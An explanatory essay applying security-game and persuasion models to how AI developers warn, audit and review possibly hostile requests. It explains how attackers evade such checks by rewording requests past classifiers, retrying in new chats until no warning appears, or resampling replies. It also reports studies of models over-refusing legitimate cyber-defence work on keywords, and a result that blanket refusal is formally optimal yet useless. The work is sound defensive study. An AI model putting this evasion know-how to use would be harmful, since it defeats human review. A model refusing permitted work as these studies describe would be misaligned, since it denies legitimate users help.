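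A developer has one advantage over an airport, because it can read a request before deciding whether to review it. *The Power of Initial Investigation in Audit Games* (Liu and Shen, 2026) models a defender who makes a first check that uses few resources but is error-prone, and then decides where to audit. In the paper's simulations, even a small budget for first checks raised the defender's payoff considerably. To see why, suppose attacks are rare, reviewers can read 10% of requests, and a classifier flags 80% of attacks and 5% of harmless requests. Choosing requests at random covers 10% of attacks. Reviewing every flagged request, then using the remaining capacity on unflagged ones, covers about 81%. The paper treats the first check's error rates as fixed, but an adversarial user can reword a request until the classifier misses it.

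### A warning on most flights

Even a well-designed schedule can leave the defender with heavy losses. *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games* (Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2015) shows this with an example in which $n-1$ air marshals protect $2n$ equally important flights. With $n=10$, there are nine marshals for twenty flights, so each flight has a marshal with probability 0.45. An attack on a flight without a marshal gives the attacker 1 and the defender −2. An attack on a flight with a marshal gives the attacker −1 and the defender 1. If there is no attack, both get 0.

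The attacker expects a payoff of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1, so he attacks, and the defender expects 0.55 × (−2) + 0.45 × 1 = −0.65. A tenth marshal would stop the attack by raising coverage to 0.5 and reducing his expected payoff to 0.

But the defender knows which flights have marshals today. Xu and colleagues add a second stage to the game, after the attacker has boarded a flight and before he acts, in which the captain either announces that a marshal is on board or says nothing. The defender commits to making the announcement on every flight with a marshal and on nine in eleven flights without one, and the attacker knows this policy.

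| | Announcement | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| How often it occurs | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that a marshal is on board | 50% | 0% |
| Attacker's best response | Give up | Attack |
| Attacker's payoff | 0 | 1 |
| Defender's payoff | 0 | −2 |

The defender now expects −0.2 instead of −0.65, with no extra marshals. Half of the announcements are bluffs, but an attacker who hears an announcement cannot do better than give up. He is indifferent between attacking and giving up, and the usual convention breaks the tie in the defender's favour. He still expects 0.1, because the attacks he abandons would have gained him nothing on average. Each would have lowered the defender's payoff by an average of 0.5. As $n$ grows, the defender's payoff without messages approaches −0.5, while its payoff with them, $-2/n$, approaches zero.

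The calculation is the same as in the confidence example, with announcements on uncovered flights replacing "confident" on wrong answers. Xu and colleagues prove that receiving messages never makes the attacker worse off, just as it never hurts the user in that example, and that under the best policy it doesn't make him better off either.

For an AI system, the closest equivalent of the announcement is a notice that a reviewer may read the request, shown after the user has typed it and before the AI answers. The security game requires that the attacker can't see whether he is covered, which is realistic for chat because users can't see reviewers. It also requires him to know the defender's policy and believe that the defender follows it, which is much less realistic. A chat user who sees a warning can also close the window and start again, whereas a passenger already on board can't switch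 flights.

### When a warning helps

Write $U_d^c$ and $U_d^u$ for the defender's payoffs from an attack on a covered and an uncovered target. Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues says that messages strictly help the defender if and only if

$$U_{att}\,\bigl(U_d^c\,U_a^u-U_a^c\,U_d^u\bigr)<0.$$

The attacker is indifferent when the odds that the target is covered are $U_a^u$ to $-U_a^c$. The expression in brackets is the sum of the defender's payoffs weighted by those odds, so it is negative when an attack at the attacker's point of indifference is bad for the defender. With the marshals it is 1 × 1 − (−1) × (−2) = −1. Since $U_{att}$ is positive, the condition holds.

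In a zero-sum game the bracket is always zero. An attack that is worth nothing to the attacker also does the defender no harm, so preventing it achieves nothing. The developer with two topics and one reviewer was playing a zero-sum game, so no warning could have helped it.

If the attacker wants to attack in a zero-sum game, warnings become useful when the payoffs change in either of two ways. The defender may lose more from a successful attack than the attacker gains, as when someone destroys an aircraft. Or the defender may gain less from a capture than the attacker loses, as when the attacker goes to prison. Both seem plausible for AI misuse, since a poisoning harms its victims more than it benefits the poisoner, and a developer gains little from closing an account.

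With the payoffs in the marshal example, warnings work only if the attacker's penalty for being caught is more than half of what he would gain from success. Suppose the penalty were only 0.1, because he could open a new account in minutes. The bracket would then be 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and warnings would not help. Only a 91% chance of being caught would deter him, and at those odds the defender would rather let him attack.

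### Luring an attack

The condition also holds if both signs are reversed, so that the attacker would rather stay away and the defender would benefit from an attack at the point where the attacker is indifferent. The defender then uses messages to attract the attacker.

Xu and colleagues describe a target where the defender gains 2 from a capture and loses 1 from a successful attack, while the attacker still loses 1 if caught and gains 1 if he succeeds. With coverage of 0.4, he attacks, and each side has an expected payoff of 0.2. If the defender raises coverage to 0.6, the attacker stays away and both get 0, so the extra protection leaves the defender worse off.

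The defender can avoid this problem by sending messages. With coverage of 0.6, it can reveal the guard a third of the time when one is present and otherwise stay silent. It is then silent 80% of the time, and a guard is present in half of those cases. Silence leaves the attacker indifferent, so by the tie rule it attacks. The defender's expected payoff is 0.8 × (0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1) = 0.4, twice its payoff at the lower coverage. Xu and colleagues prove that with the best messages, extra coverage on a target never hurts the defender.

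This is the logic of a honeypot, a computer that legitimate users never touch, so any activity on it reveals an intruder. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, list honeypots among six kinds of defensive deception. A developer could similarly put a seemingly unguarded model online to find out who attacks it and how. The arithmetic works only if an attack on an uncovered target does little damage, so the decoy must have nothing dangerous to give away. Hidden degradation can meet that requirement on a real service by giving a suspected attacker a useless answer. However, a wrongly suspected benign user gets the same answer.

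### Warning first and auditing later

The captain's announcement reflects something the defender already knows, but a developer that samples its logs at the end of the day shows a warning before it knows whether anyone will read the request. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies this order of events in a hospital. When an employee opens a patient's record in suspicious circumstances, such as sharing the patient's surname, the system can warn that the access may be investigated. The employee then proceeds or quits, and auditors examine some of the accesses after the day ends. The hospital commits to probabilities for each combination of warning and audit, and later carries out the audits that those probabilities require.

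An expert supplied the payoffs for the surname alert. A snooping employee gains 400 if nobody audits the access and loses 2,000 if somebody does. The hospital gains 100 from an audit that catches him and loses 400 from a miss. This example assumes that the hospital can audit 10% of these alerts and ignores the cost of deterring legitimate staff. Without warnings, the employee expects to gain 160 and goes ahead, and the hospital expects to lose 350. With the best warning policy, the hospital warns on 60% of alerts and audits one in six of those, which is just enough to make him quit. It never audits the other 40%, where he still goes ahead, and its expected loss falls to 160. A few audits can support many warnings here because the penalty is five times the gain, whereas half of the warnings in the marshal example had to be true.

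Yan and colleagues tested their method on records of 10.75 million accesses at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which produced about 460 alerts a day. Compared with the best policy without warnings, the method improved the auditor's expected payoff by 16% with up to 30 audits a day and by 77% with up to 70. The access records were real but the attacker's behavior was calculated, so these figures do not measure any fall in snooping. The improvement shrank as the assumed loss from scaring off legitimate users rose, and in their analysis the best policy is never to warn if this loss is high enough.

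This model is the closest of these to an AI request that a person may review later. Yan and colleagues' method took 0.06 seconds per alert on a laptop, so it is fast enough for a developer to use. But a hospital knows its employees by name and can dismiss them, while a developer often has only a user's email address.

### Trying again

Under the optimal policies for the marshals and the surname alert, the absence of a warning proves that there is no cover. An attacker who gets a warning can therefore leave and come back until he doesn't get one. Xu and colleagues leave open what happens when an attacker inspects several targets before choosing, but the danger is easy to calculate from their example. Suppose each attempt independently has a 10% chance of producing no warning, repeated attempts carry no penalty, and the attacker strikes the first time he gets no warning or gives up when his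 attempts run out.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one silence | Defender's payoff with messages | Defender's payoff without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −0.20 | −0.65 |
| 2 | 19% | −0.38 | −0.65 |
| 3 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.65 |
| 4 | 34% | −0.69 | −0.65 |
| 10 | 65% | −1.30 | −0.65 |
| Unlimited | 100% | −2.00 | −0.65 |

From the fourth attempt on, the policy does worse than silence. If the attacker can make unlimited attempts without penalty, no other policy can beat silence either, because he waits for the message that implies the lowest chance of cover. His beliefs must average to the prior, so that chance is at most 0.45, the chance he would face if the defender sent no messages.

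Attackers of AI systems can often try again with almost no effort, by rewording a request or opening a new chat. In this example, another attempt has a 10% chance of winning a prize worth 1, so a small loss of 0.1 per attempt would remove the incentive. A waiting period or a limit on new accounts might impose such a loss.

Yan and colleagues instead have the hospital remember who received a warning. An employee who backs out after a warning has drawn attention to himself but done nothing that can be punished. If he returns and gets in without a warning, the hospital audits him from a reserve, which they set at 1% or 5% of the budget. If he tries again on a later day, he faces the audit rate for warned accesses, even if no warning appears the second time. Covering half of the retries that get no warning would remove the gain from trying again under the marshals' payoffs, and auditing one in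 six would be enough under the hospital's payoffs for the surname alert.

This requires the defender to recognise a returning attacker. A developer could also fix its decision for each account and topic, so that repeating a request always produces the same message. Neither measure works against someone with a supply of new accounts, and the second also fails if the software treats a reworded request as a new one.

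The content of a reply can also help an attacker's next attempt. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) treats an attempt to make a model break its rules as a series of rounds. In each round the defender picks a reply, which the attacker sees before writing the next prompt. According to the paper, redirecting the user to another topic can look safe in itself and still put the attacker in the best position for later rounds. A defender should therefore work backwards from the end of the conversation and value each reply by what it lets the attacker do next. The defender here commits to one reply at a time, whereas Xu and colleagues' defender commits to a rule for all replies.

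### Disclosure before the attacker chooses

An attacker who can inspect many targets is in much the same position as one who hears the defender's message before picking a target. *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security* (Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) analyses the case where the attacker hears the message first. The defender in this model also has private information about the targets, such as how valuable or vulnerable each one currently is.

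In their example, two rhinos graze each day in either the lowlands or the mountains. Each area has two pastures, and the rhinos always choose the same area but different pastures. They choose the lowlands 55% of the time. A ranger knows from radio tags which area the rhinos are in and guards one of its two pastures at random. A poacher gains 2 if he finds an unguarded rhino, loses 1 if the ranger catches him with one, and loses 0.5 if he goes to an empty pasture. The ranger loses 10 if the poacher kills a rhino.

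If the ranger says nothing, the poacher goes to the lowlands, where his expected payoff is 0.05 and hers is −2.75. She can instead commit to announcing "lowlands" on two in eleven of the days when the rhinos are there, and to giving the same uninformative statement on all other days. After that statement, the two areas are equally likely and the poacher expects a payoff of 0 from hunting, so he stays at home. She announces "lowlands" on one day in ten, and on those days he hunts and she loses 5 on average. Her overall payoff rises to −0.5, and his is still 0.05. As the rhinos' preference for the lowlands shrinks towards zero, the ratio of her loss without disclosure to her loss with it grows without limit.

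The ranger gains by revealing something about the rhinos. Rabinovich and colleagues prove that if the defender's only private information is where its guards are, it does best to disclose nothing before the attacker chooses, because any hint about the guards helps him avoid them. Disclosure also doesn't help the defender in zero-sum games. In about 2,475 randomly generated games, the benefit of disclosure increased with the number of possible states of the targets and decreased as the two sides' interests became more directly opposed.

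By analogy, the result about guards suggests that an AI developer should not announce in advance which topics its reviewers are watching that day. Including this information in a warning about a particular request may help, provided the attacker cannot easily switch to another request. The rhino policy is harder to copy because the developer would occasionally have to announce which of its models was currently vulnerable.

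Rabinovich and colleagues call their model "openly manipulative" because the attacker uses the defender's message even though he knows it was designed to exploit him.

### Bluffs that an attacker can test

All these gains depend on a policy that the defender fixed in advance. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) show what can happen without one in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*. In their model, a state privately knows whether it would fight for a territory. It can make a threat that would be embarrassing to abandon, but if the embarrassment is too mild, states that would back down make the same threat as states that would fight, so challengers sometimes test it. Some of them meet a state that does fight, and wars are therefore more frequent than when states signal through costly actions such as military exercises.

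Sawada and colleagues propose that the state commit, before it knows its own resolve, to a rule that links resolve to visible actions. The actions then only have to be distinguishable, not burdensome enough to discourage imitation, so the state uses the least burdensome one. If the state is likely to be resolute, the best rule has it take the burdensome action only when it is not resolute. Inaction then becomes a sign of strength, whereas in the air marshals case silence is a sign of weakness. Sawada and colleagues suggest laws and automated algorithms as ways to make such a rule binding. Software that issues warnings by a fixed rule would be one such algorithm.

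An attacker may also be able to detect a bluff. Pawlick and Zhu (2017), in *Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security*, model a sender who cannot commit to a strategy in advance and a receiver who has an imperfect lie detector. The receiver wants to guess the state, and the sender wants him to guess wrong. The air-marshal payoffs fit this pattern, because the defender would like attacks on covered flights and none on uncovered ones. Without a detector, always lying works as well for the sender as always telling the truth. With a good enough detector, the sender tells the truth in the more common state for some priors, and the receiver always benefits.

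Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, work out the full model. Complete honesty is never an equilibrium, because the sender would always want to exploit a receiver who trusted it. How truthful the sender is depends on the detector's error rates. Let $\beta$ be the share of false messages that set off the alarm and $\alpha$ the share of true messages that do. The results below apply their formulas to two detectors with the same gap between $\beta$ and $\alpha$. They assume that the prior is in the middle range, where the receiver acts on the alarm, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad for the receiver.

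| Detector | Alarms on false messages ($\beta$) | Alarms on true messages ($\alpha$) | Share of messages that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches most lies, with many false alarms | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Misses more lies, with few false alarms | 70% | 10% | 25% |

Pawlick and colleagues apply the model to a network in which some computers are honeypots. The defender can make a honeypot look busy or a real system look idle, and the attacker may detect the software that does this. When 28% of the computers are honeypots, the attacker has the first detector in the table, and the stakes are somewhat different, the defender shows real systems as they are about 91% of the time and does the same for honeypots about 47% of the time. The attacker believes what he sees if the detector raises no alarm, and disbelieves it after five in six alarms.

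A better detector sometimes helps the defender as well. If only 10% of the computers are honeypots and the detector is poor, the attacker ignores it and attacks everything, which badly damages the real systems. If the detector is good, he heeds it and attacks less often. But if 40% are honeypots, the defender does best when the detector is poor.

An adversarial user could test a developer's warnings with throwaway accounts, seeing whether any are closed after a warning. By analogy with the honeypots, a developer that reviews few requests might benefit from letting such tests show whether warnings are real, because an attacker who can verify nothing may disregard every warning. This depends on attackers calculating as they do in the model, and people can respond to bluffs differently.

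## One policy for benign and adversarial users

The security games above assumed that only attackers react to a warning. In practice, a parent asking about cleaning products and a poisoner both see the notice that a reviewer may read their request, and either may leave the conversation. A developer that can't tell them apart needs one policy for both.

Game theorists call this a Bayesian Stackelberg game. The leader commits first, as before, but the follower has a private type, and the leader knows only how common each type is. *Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Xu, Freeman et al., 2016) adds messages to this game. The leader now commits to both a random choice of action and a rule for what she will tell the follower about the action she took.

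### When every type sees the same message

Messages are useless to the leader if she can choose her action freely, has no private information beyond that action, and sends every type the same message.

To see why, suppose one message leads followers to believe that the leader took a certain action with probability 0.7, and another leads them to put the probability at 0.2. Her overall payoff is an average of her payoffs after each message, so at least one message gives her at least the average. She can therefore drop the messages and take the action with the probability that followers assign to it after the better message. They will then always respond as they would have to that message.

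An ordinary persuasion problem offers no such shortcut, because the sender can't choose the state. A developer whose answers are right 60% of the time can't choose to be right 75% of the time. In the two-stage game with the air marshals, the defender would give every flight the 50% coverage that an announcement implies, but it has one marshal too few. The announcements also vary from flight to flight, so the attacker hears only the one for the flight he has already chosen.

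A developer with too few reviewers is in the defender's position. If it had enough reviewers to set any review rate, a varying notice shown to all users would do no better than choosing the best rate and keeping to it.

### Different messages for different types

Xu, Freeman and colleagues use a business example to show what private messages can add. A leading firm has one research team, which can work on product 1, work on product 2 or take a holiday. A start-up is deciding whether to enter the market. It can make only one product, and the firm knows only that this is product 1 with probability 0.55 and product 2 with probability 0.45. The firm earns 1 if the start-up stays out and nothing if it enters. A start-up that makes product 1 gains 2 by entering, but loses 1 if the team is working on product 1. A start-up that makes product 2 gains 1 by entering, but loses 1 if the team is working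 on product 2.

A product-1 start-up stays out if the chance that the team is on product 1 is at least 2/3, and a product-2 start-up stays out if the chance that the team is on product 2 is at least 1/2. The two thresholds add up to more than 1, so the firm can't deter both types. Without messages, its best plan is to deter the more common type, for a payoff of 0.55.

Now suppose the firm learns the start-up's type only after the team has begun work and can't be moved. The firm assigns the team to each product with probability 1/2. That is enough to deter a product-2 start-up without telling it anything. The firm tells a product-1 start-up to stay out whenever the team is on product 1, and half the time when the team is on product 2. The message raises the start-up's estimate of the chance of competition to 2/3, which is just enough to keep it out. The firm can send this message 75% of the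 time.

This plan fails if the firm has to ask the start-up what it makes, because a product-2 start-up gains by lying. If it answers truthfully, it learns nothing and has an expected payoff of 0. If it claims to make product 1, it hears "stay out" with probability 3/4. When it hears this, the team is on product 1 with probability 2/3, so the start-up enters and gains 1/3 on average. Lying therefore has an expected payoff of 1/4.

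A plan that relies on reports must be incentive compatible, so that neither type gains by posing as the other. Let $p^{\theta}_{ij}$ be the probability that the leader takes action $i$ and recommends $j$ to a follower who reports type $\theta$, and let $b^{\theta}_{ij}$ be that type's payoff. For every other type $\beta$ that the follower could claim to be, the plan must satisfy

$$\sum_j\sum_i p^{\theta}_{ij}\,b^{\theta}_{ij}\;\ge\;\sum_j\max_{j'}\sum_i p^{\beta}_{ij}\,b^{\theta}_{ij'}.$$

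The right side has a maximum because a liar doesn't have to follow the recommendation. The last column of the table shows the best plan that passes this test.

| | No messages | Firm knows the type | Firm asks the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the team is on product 1, on product 2, on holiday | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 6/11, 4/11, 1/11 |
| Product-1 start-up stays out | 100% | 75% | 82% |
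| Product-2 start-up stays out | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Firm's payoff | 0.55 | 0.8625 | 0.777 |

The paper gives the last two payoffs as 0.875 and 17/22 (about 0.773). Those figures weight the two types equally, but the table uses the paper's stated probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. The policies are optimal under either weighting.

The last column depends on the holiday, even though the team does no work then. If the team could only work on product 1 or product 2, there would be two possible states, and Kolotilin and colleagues' result for that case is that asking for the type achieves nothing that a public message could not. A public message achieves nothing here either, so the firm would be back at 0.55. With only two assignments, any news that encourages one start-up discourages the other. News that the team is on holiday encourages both, so the firm can use the same idle days to reward either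 type for an honest answer.

Xu, Freeman and colleagues prove that the leader always does at least as well when she knows the types as when she has to ask, and at least as well when she asks as when she sends no messages. In a zero-sum game, all three payoffs are equal. In their simulated games, the leader's payoff fell as the number of types grew, because she had to make a single choice of action for all of them.

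Messages also make the best plan easier to compute in ordinary games with a short list of actions. Finding that plan without messages is NP-hard, meaning computer scientists expect no fast method for it, but a linear program can find it when messages are allowed. In security games, the defender has a huge number of ways to place its guards, and the problem is NP-hard even with messages and even if each type of attacker is interested in at most four targets. The proofs assume that followers don't share their messages with each other, and the paper leaves open what happens when they do. This matters for any developer that tells different users different things, because users of chat models often share prompts and screenshots.

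### Asking for proof

*Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design* (2022) applies the same idea to persuasion. Before the sender learns the state, it offers the receiver a menu of disclosure policies, one for each type, and commits to using whichever one matches the receiver's report. A developer could do this by letting users say whether they are, for instance, nurses or security researchers, but it would have to design the menu so that nobody gained by misreporting their type.

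The alternative is to make people prove what they say. In the start-up example, having to rely on the start-up's word lowers the firm's payoff from 0.8625 to 0.777. The firm could recover the whole difference with a fairly crude check, because it needs only a test that a product-2 start-up can't pass. Under the plan for known types, only the product-2 start-up wants to lie, since a product-1 start-up expects 1/2 whether it lies or tells the truth.

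*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) defines such tests in general terms. One type ranks above another if it can pass every test and support every claim that the other can. Verification is one-sided when people can hide a qualification but can't fake one.

An identity check for sensitive AI uses works similarly. A developer that gives fuller answers to verified security professionals has to keep impostors from getting those answers, but it doesn't need to stop professionals from using the ordinary service. The check fails if an adversarial user steals a credential or legitimately holds one.

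If a model believed every user who claimed to be authorised, adversarial users could get its help by making the same claim. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyber-defence competition, in which every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, ranging from 6.6% for an open-source model to 19.5% for a safety-focused one. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them, and this effect persisted when users said the work was authorised. The paper attributes the pattern to keyword matching, so the models probably weren't reasoning about who might be lying.

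### Warnings on hospital records

Most security games leave benign people out of the defender's payoff, but the hospital audit game of Yan and colleagues includes them. In 2018, Vanderbilt University Medical Center introduced a pop-up warning on the records of celebrities and other public figures. To open one of these records, an employee had to give a reason, knowing that the hospital might audit the access later. The hospital had not optimised when to warn or what to audit. A warning could turn away a nurse who needed the record, and in three months of alert logs, employees gave up on opening the record after 18.6% of warnings.

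Yan and colleagues treat nearly all of these people as benign, because attacks on hospital records are extremely rare. Their hospital maximises

$$p_0\,U_d^c+q_0\,U_d^u-\sum_t w_t\,P_t\,E_t\,c_t.$$

The first two terms are its payoff from an attacker who gets no warning. Here $p_0$ is the probability of no warning followed by an audit, and $q_0$ is the probability of no warning and no audit. An attacker who gets a warning quits and contributes 0. The last term is the loss from benign employees deterred by warnings. For each type of alert $t$, $w_t$ is the probability of a warning, $P_t$ is the probability that a benign employee then quits, $E_t$ is the number of alerts still expected that day, and $c_t$ is the loss each time a benign employee quits.

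It follows that the hospital should warn only on the type of alert that the attacker finds most attractive. Nobody attacks through the other types, so warnings there would only deter staff. The hospital should audit each type at the same rate as it would without warnings. Having the option to warn never lowers the hospital's expected payoff, because the hospital can always choose not to warn. It should stop warning once the expected loss from deterred staff over the rest of the day exceeds the loss from one missed attack.

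If an attacker ignored a warning on a surname alert, and the hospital audited one in six warned accesses, the hospital would lose about 317 on average. A warning that reaches an attacker prevents that loss. The hospital expects about 197 surname alerts a day, and warning on all of them would turn away about 37 benign employees. At the start of the day, warnings are therefore worthwhile only if the hospital loses less than about 8.7 from each abandoned task, which is 317 divided by the roughly 37 employees turned away. (The rule about one missed attack gives a looser limit of 10.9.) The limit rises as fewer alerts remain in the day.

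The first result relies on the hospital knowing what the attacker wants. Yan and colleagues assume a single, perfectly rational attacker with fixed payoffs, which they list as a limitation. If one employee wanted to look up relatives and another wanted to look up neighbours, warnings on a single type of alert would miss one of them.

They tested the method on access records that covered 56 working days in 2017 and contained more than 26,000 alerts of seven types. Some types flagged employees who shared a patient's surname, department or address, or who lived within half a mile of the patient. In each of 15 trials, the method learned the usual flow of alerts from 41 days and then handled the next day's alerts one at a time. The table shows how much the hospital's expected payoff improved over the best policy without warnings, with 1% of the audit budget set aside for people who try again.

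| Audits available per day | Loss of 1 per deterred employee | Loss of 5 | Loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16% | 11% | 7% |
| 50 | 47% | 41% | 36% |
| 70 | 77% | 69% | 69% |

The smallest improvement in any setting was 2.9%, with 30 audits, a loss of 10 and 5% of the budget set aside. With 50 audits and a loss of 5, cutting the benign staff's quit rate to a tenth of its observed level also lowered the hospital's average expected loss from 209 to 181. Yan and colleagues suggest training staff so that fewer abandon legitimate work, and refining the alerts so that fewer harmless accesses trigger one.

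Reserving audits for people who back out after a warning and then return reduces the improvement fairly little. With 50 audits and a loss of 1, raising the reserve from 1% to 5% lowers the improvement from 47% to 43%. In a mixed population, though, a nurse may close the warning, check that she is allowed to proceed and come back, which looks the same as a snooper returning. She may then face an audit, although it should clear her.

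Attackers might also wait until evening, when the forecast number of further alerts is close to zero and the audit budget is nearly used up. The method counters this by keeping the forecast at an earlier, higher level, so the remaining audits last longer.

### How many flagged requests must be hostile

The hospital's calculation reduces to a comparison that works for any warning. If a warning saves $s$ when the requester is hostile and loses $c$ when the requester is benign, it pays on average only if the hostile share of flagged requests is greater than

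$$\frac{c}{s+c}.$$

Suppose a warning saves 0.5 when it reaches a hostile requester, as in the air-marshal example, and loses 0.2 when it reaches a benign one. The warning then has a net benefit on average only if more than 2/7 (about 29%) of flagged requests are hostile.

That requirement is hard to meet when hostile requests are rare. The next table uses the classifier from the previous section, which flags 80% of attacks and 5% of harmless requests. These numbers are made up for illustration.

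| Hostile share of all requests | Hostile share of flagged requests | Average gain per warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | −0.19 |
| 1% | 14% | −0.10 |
| 2.4% | 28% | 0.00 |
| 5% | 46% | +0.12 |

If one request in a hundred is hostile, about 86% of the warnings go to benign users, and the developer does better without them. If a more accurate classifier flagged only 1% of harmless requests, 45% of flagged requests would be hostile, and warnings would be worth giving.

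The hospital can tolerate far more false positives because a warning saves it 317 when the employee is snooping and loses it an average of only 0.186 when the employee is benign, if each deterred benign employee counts as a loss of 1. Warnings are therefore worthwhile if more than about one alert in 1,700 involves snooping. A developer may be in a similar position when it warns about catastrophic misuse, but probably not when it warns about rude jokes. Hospital staff also have a professional reason to click through a warning, so the 18.6% who quit after a warning may be a poor guide to how chat users would behave.

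### Models built for chatbots

Only a few published models include a chatbot. The one in *Sweet Little Lies* (2026) is the closest to Kamenica and Gentzkow's. An emotional-support chatbot can tell the user that their emotional state is bad, and the user engages with it only if they believe this with probability at least $x$. Like the prosecutor's, the chatbot's best policy is to send the message in every bad state and in some good ones.

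Suppose the prior probability of a bad state is 0.3, and the user is persuaded once they think its probability is at least $x$. At $x=0.5$, the sender sends the message in three of every seven good states. For a more sceptical user, at $x=0.75$, this falls to one in seven, so the messages sceptics get are true more often. The model covers users who differ in how much persuading they need, but not users who want to misuse the answer.

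Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, do include hidden intent. Their system picks one of several candidate replies, including a refusal, without knowing whether the user is benign or adversarial. In the underlying game, chance decides whether the reply earns credit for helpfulness or a penalty for excess risk, and the system must use the same mixture of replies in both cases. If the penalty is heavy enough, the problem becomes a linear program:

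$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_i \pi_i M_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i \pi_i\Delta_i\le T.$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the probability of reply $i$, $M_i$ and $\Delta_i$ are how much more helpful and how much riskier that reply is than a refusal, and $T$ is a cap on the average extra risk. A refusal has $M_i = \Delta_i = 0$, so a policy of always refusing satisfies the cap.

Suppose a full answer about cleaning products has a helpfulness of 1 and a risk of 0.4, a partial answer has 0.6 and 0.1, and the risk cap is 0.2. A simple filter that discards every reply above the cap would always give the partial answer. The linear program gives the full answer a third of the time and the partial one otherwise, which raises average helpfulness from 0.6 to 0.73. But an adversarial user who can ask three times, with a fresh draw each time, has a 70% chance of getting the full answer at least once. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh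 study single exchanges and leave longer conversations to future work. They note that a system can fix the random seed or always choose the most probable reply. Always choosing the most probable reply would remove the risk from repeated draws here, but users would only ever get the partial answer.

The scores come from asking the model itself whether each reply is helpful or potentially harmful. If the risk scores could be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, lowering the cap by $2\varepsilon$ guarantees that the true average risk stays within the original cap. Across five open-weight models and four benchmarks, the method was best or tied for best in 14 of 20 comparisons. It did worst with the smallest model, whose scores were poorly calibrated.

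In a separate test on 440 unsafe requests, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh used risk scores from an outside safety classifier. Their method chose a safe reply 419 times, compared with 338 for the best simple cut-off. A system that refused everything would have scored 440, so they also tested benign requests separately. On those, their method performed about as well as the simpler methods.

*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which the defender's payoff depends only on whether a malicious user causes harm. It proves that, as long as refusing every request causes no harm, a defender that always refuses gets the highest possible payoff whatever the attacker does. This policy is an equilibrium even though it is useless to everybody. The paper therefore proposes a separate objective for usefulness, which is to maximise the worst-case helpfulness to benign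 users among the policies that never fail against malicious ones.

They also show when those two aims conflict. Suppose the same request is useful to answer in a benign user's conversation and harmful to answer in a malicious user's, and the defender sees only the request. If the defender answers with probability $a$, it fails against the malicious user with probability $a$. To guarantee no failures, it must set $a$ to zero, so the benign user never gets an answer. Access to the earlier conversation can resolve this if the two conversations differ, but not for paired requests like those of Zheng and colleagues, where the wording is identical and nothing came before it. A developer that won't accept any failure must then refuse both users, however rare the malicious one is. The Bayesian models avoid this conclusion because they weight each type of user by how common it is.

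Bimaj (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Information Disclosure in Medical Chatbots*, a master's thesis at the University of Padua, takes the Bayesian approach. It reverses the roles used so far, with the user as the sender, whose question is a signal of intent, and the chatbot as the receiver. The chatbot estimates the probability $p$ that the user is an attacker, and then allows the request, restricts it or asks for clarification. If $r$ is the value of helping an honest user and $k$ the damage from helping an attacker, allowing beats restricting when

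$$p\le\frac{r}{r+k}.$$

Bimaj sets $r=2$ and $k=1$, so the chatbot prefers to allow a request until the chance of an attack reaches two-thirds. With $k=100$ and $r=1$, it would prefer to restrict a request whenever that chance was above 1%.

In the thesis, the chatbot allows a request if the probability that the user is an attacker is below 0.39, asks for clarification from there up to 0.79, and restricts anything higher. Bimaj read these cut-offs off a plot, and solving the thesis's formulas gives slightly lower values, 0.36 and 0.77. The upper cut-off is hard to justify because it comes from comparing restriction with a second round of clarification. Under the thesis's payoffs, a first round is better than restricting at every probability, even when the user is certainly an attacker. Bimaj describes the numbers for how well clarification works as heuristic, so the cut-offs illustrate a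 method and shouldn't serve as recommendations.

Estimating $p$ was also difficult. ChatGPT scored 2,000 questions for how adversarial they seemed, and a classifier trained on most of them was tested on the other 400. The classifier recognised 47 of the 83 questions that ChatGPT had labelled as coming from attackers, and about 90% of those it had labelled honest. These labels are based on how a question looks, which can differ from what the person asking it wants. According to the thesis, strategic attackers can be expected to choose questions that look harmless.

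Clarifying questions also give attackers information. The thesis describes three rounds of clarification in which attackers begin with innocuous questions, watch how the chatbot reacts and grow bolder. Its formula for clarifying includes a small penalty for the extra time but none for what the attacker learns.

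## How much uncertainty to reveal

When a model answers a question, its developer still has to choose how precisely to tell the user how reliable the answer is. Calibration is an obvious standard, but a message can be calibrated without helping the user at all. Calibration only requires that 75% of the answers a model calls 75% certain are right, and likewise for other levels of certainty.

### Calibration and usefulness

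In the running example, the developer's best policy attaches "confident" to every right answer and to half of the wrong ones. Replacing "confident" with "75% likely to be right" and the hedge with "0% likely to be right" would make both statements perfectly calibrated. Labeling every answer "60% likely to be right" would also be calibrated. Yet the user gains nothing under either policy, but would gain 0.6 under full disclosure.

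Jain and Perchet (2024) prove in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* that this problem is general. Their receiver doesn't know the sender's policy, but checks its record and trusts the forecasts as long as the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. A weather forecaster who knows that the chance of rain is 80% on some days and 20% on others can pass this test by announcing 60% and 40%, if she mixes the two kinds of day in the right proportions. She can't pass by announcing 100% and 0%, because the observed frequencies wouldn't match. The sender can therefore make forecasts that are less precise than what it knows, but not more precise. If the penalty for failing is large enough, the sender's best long-run payoff is exactly the same as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model.

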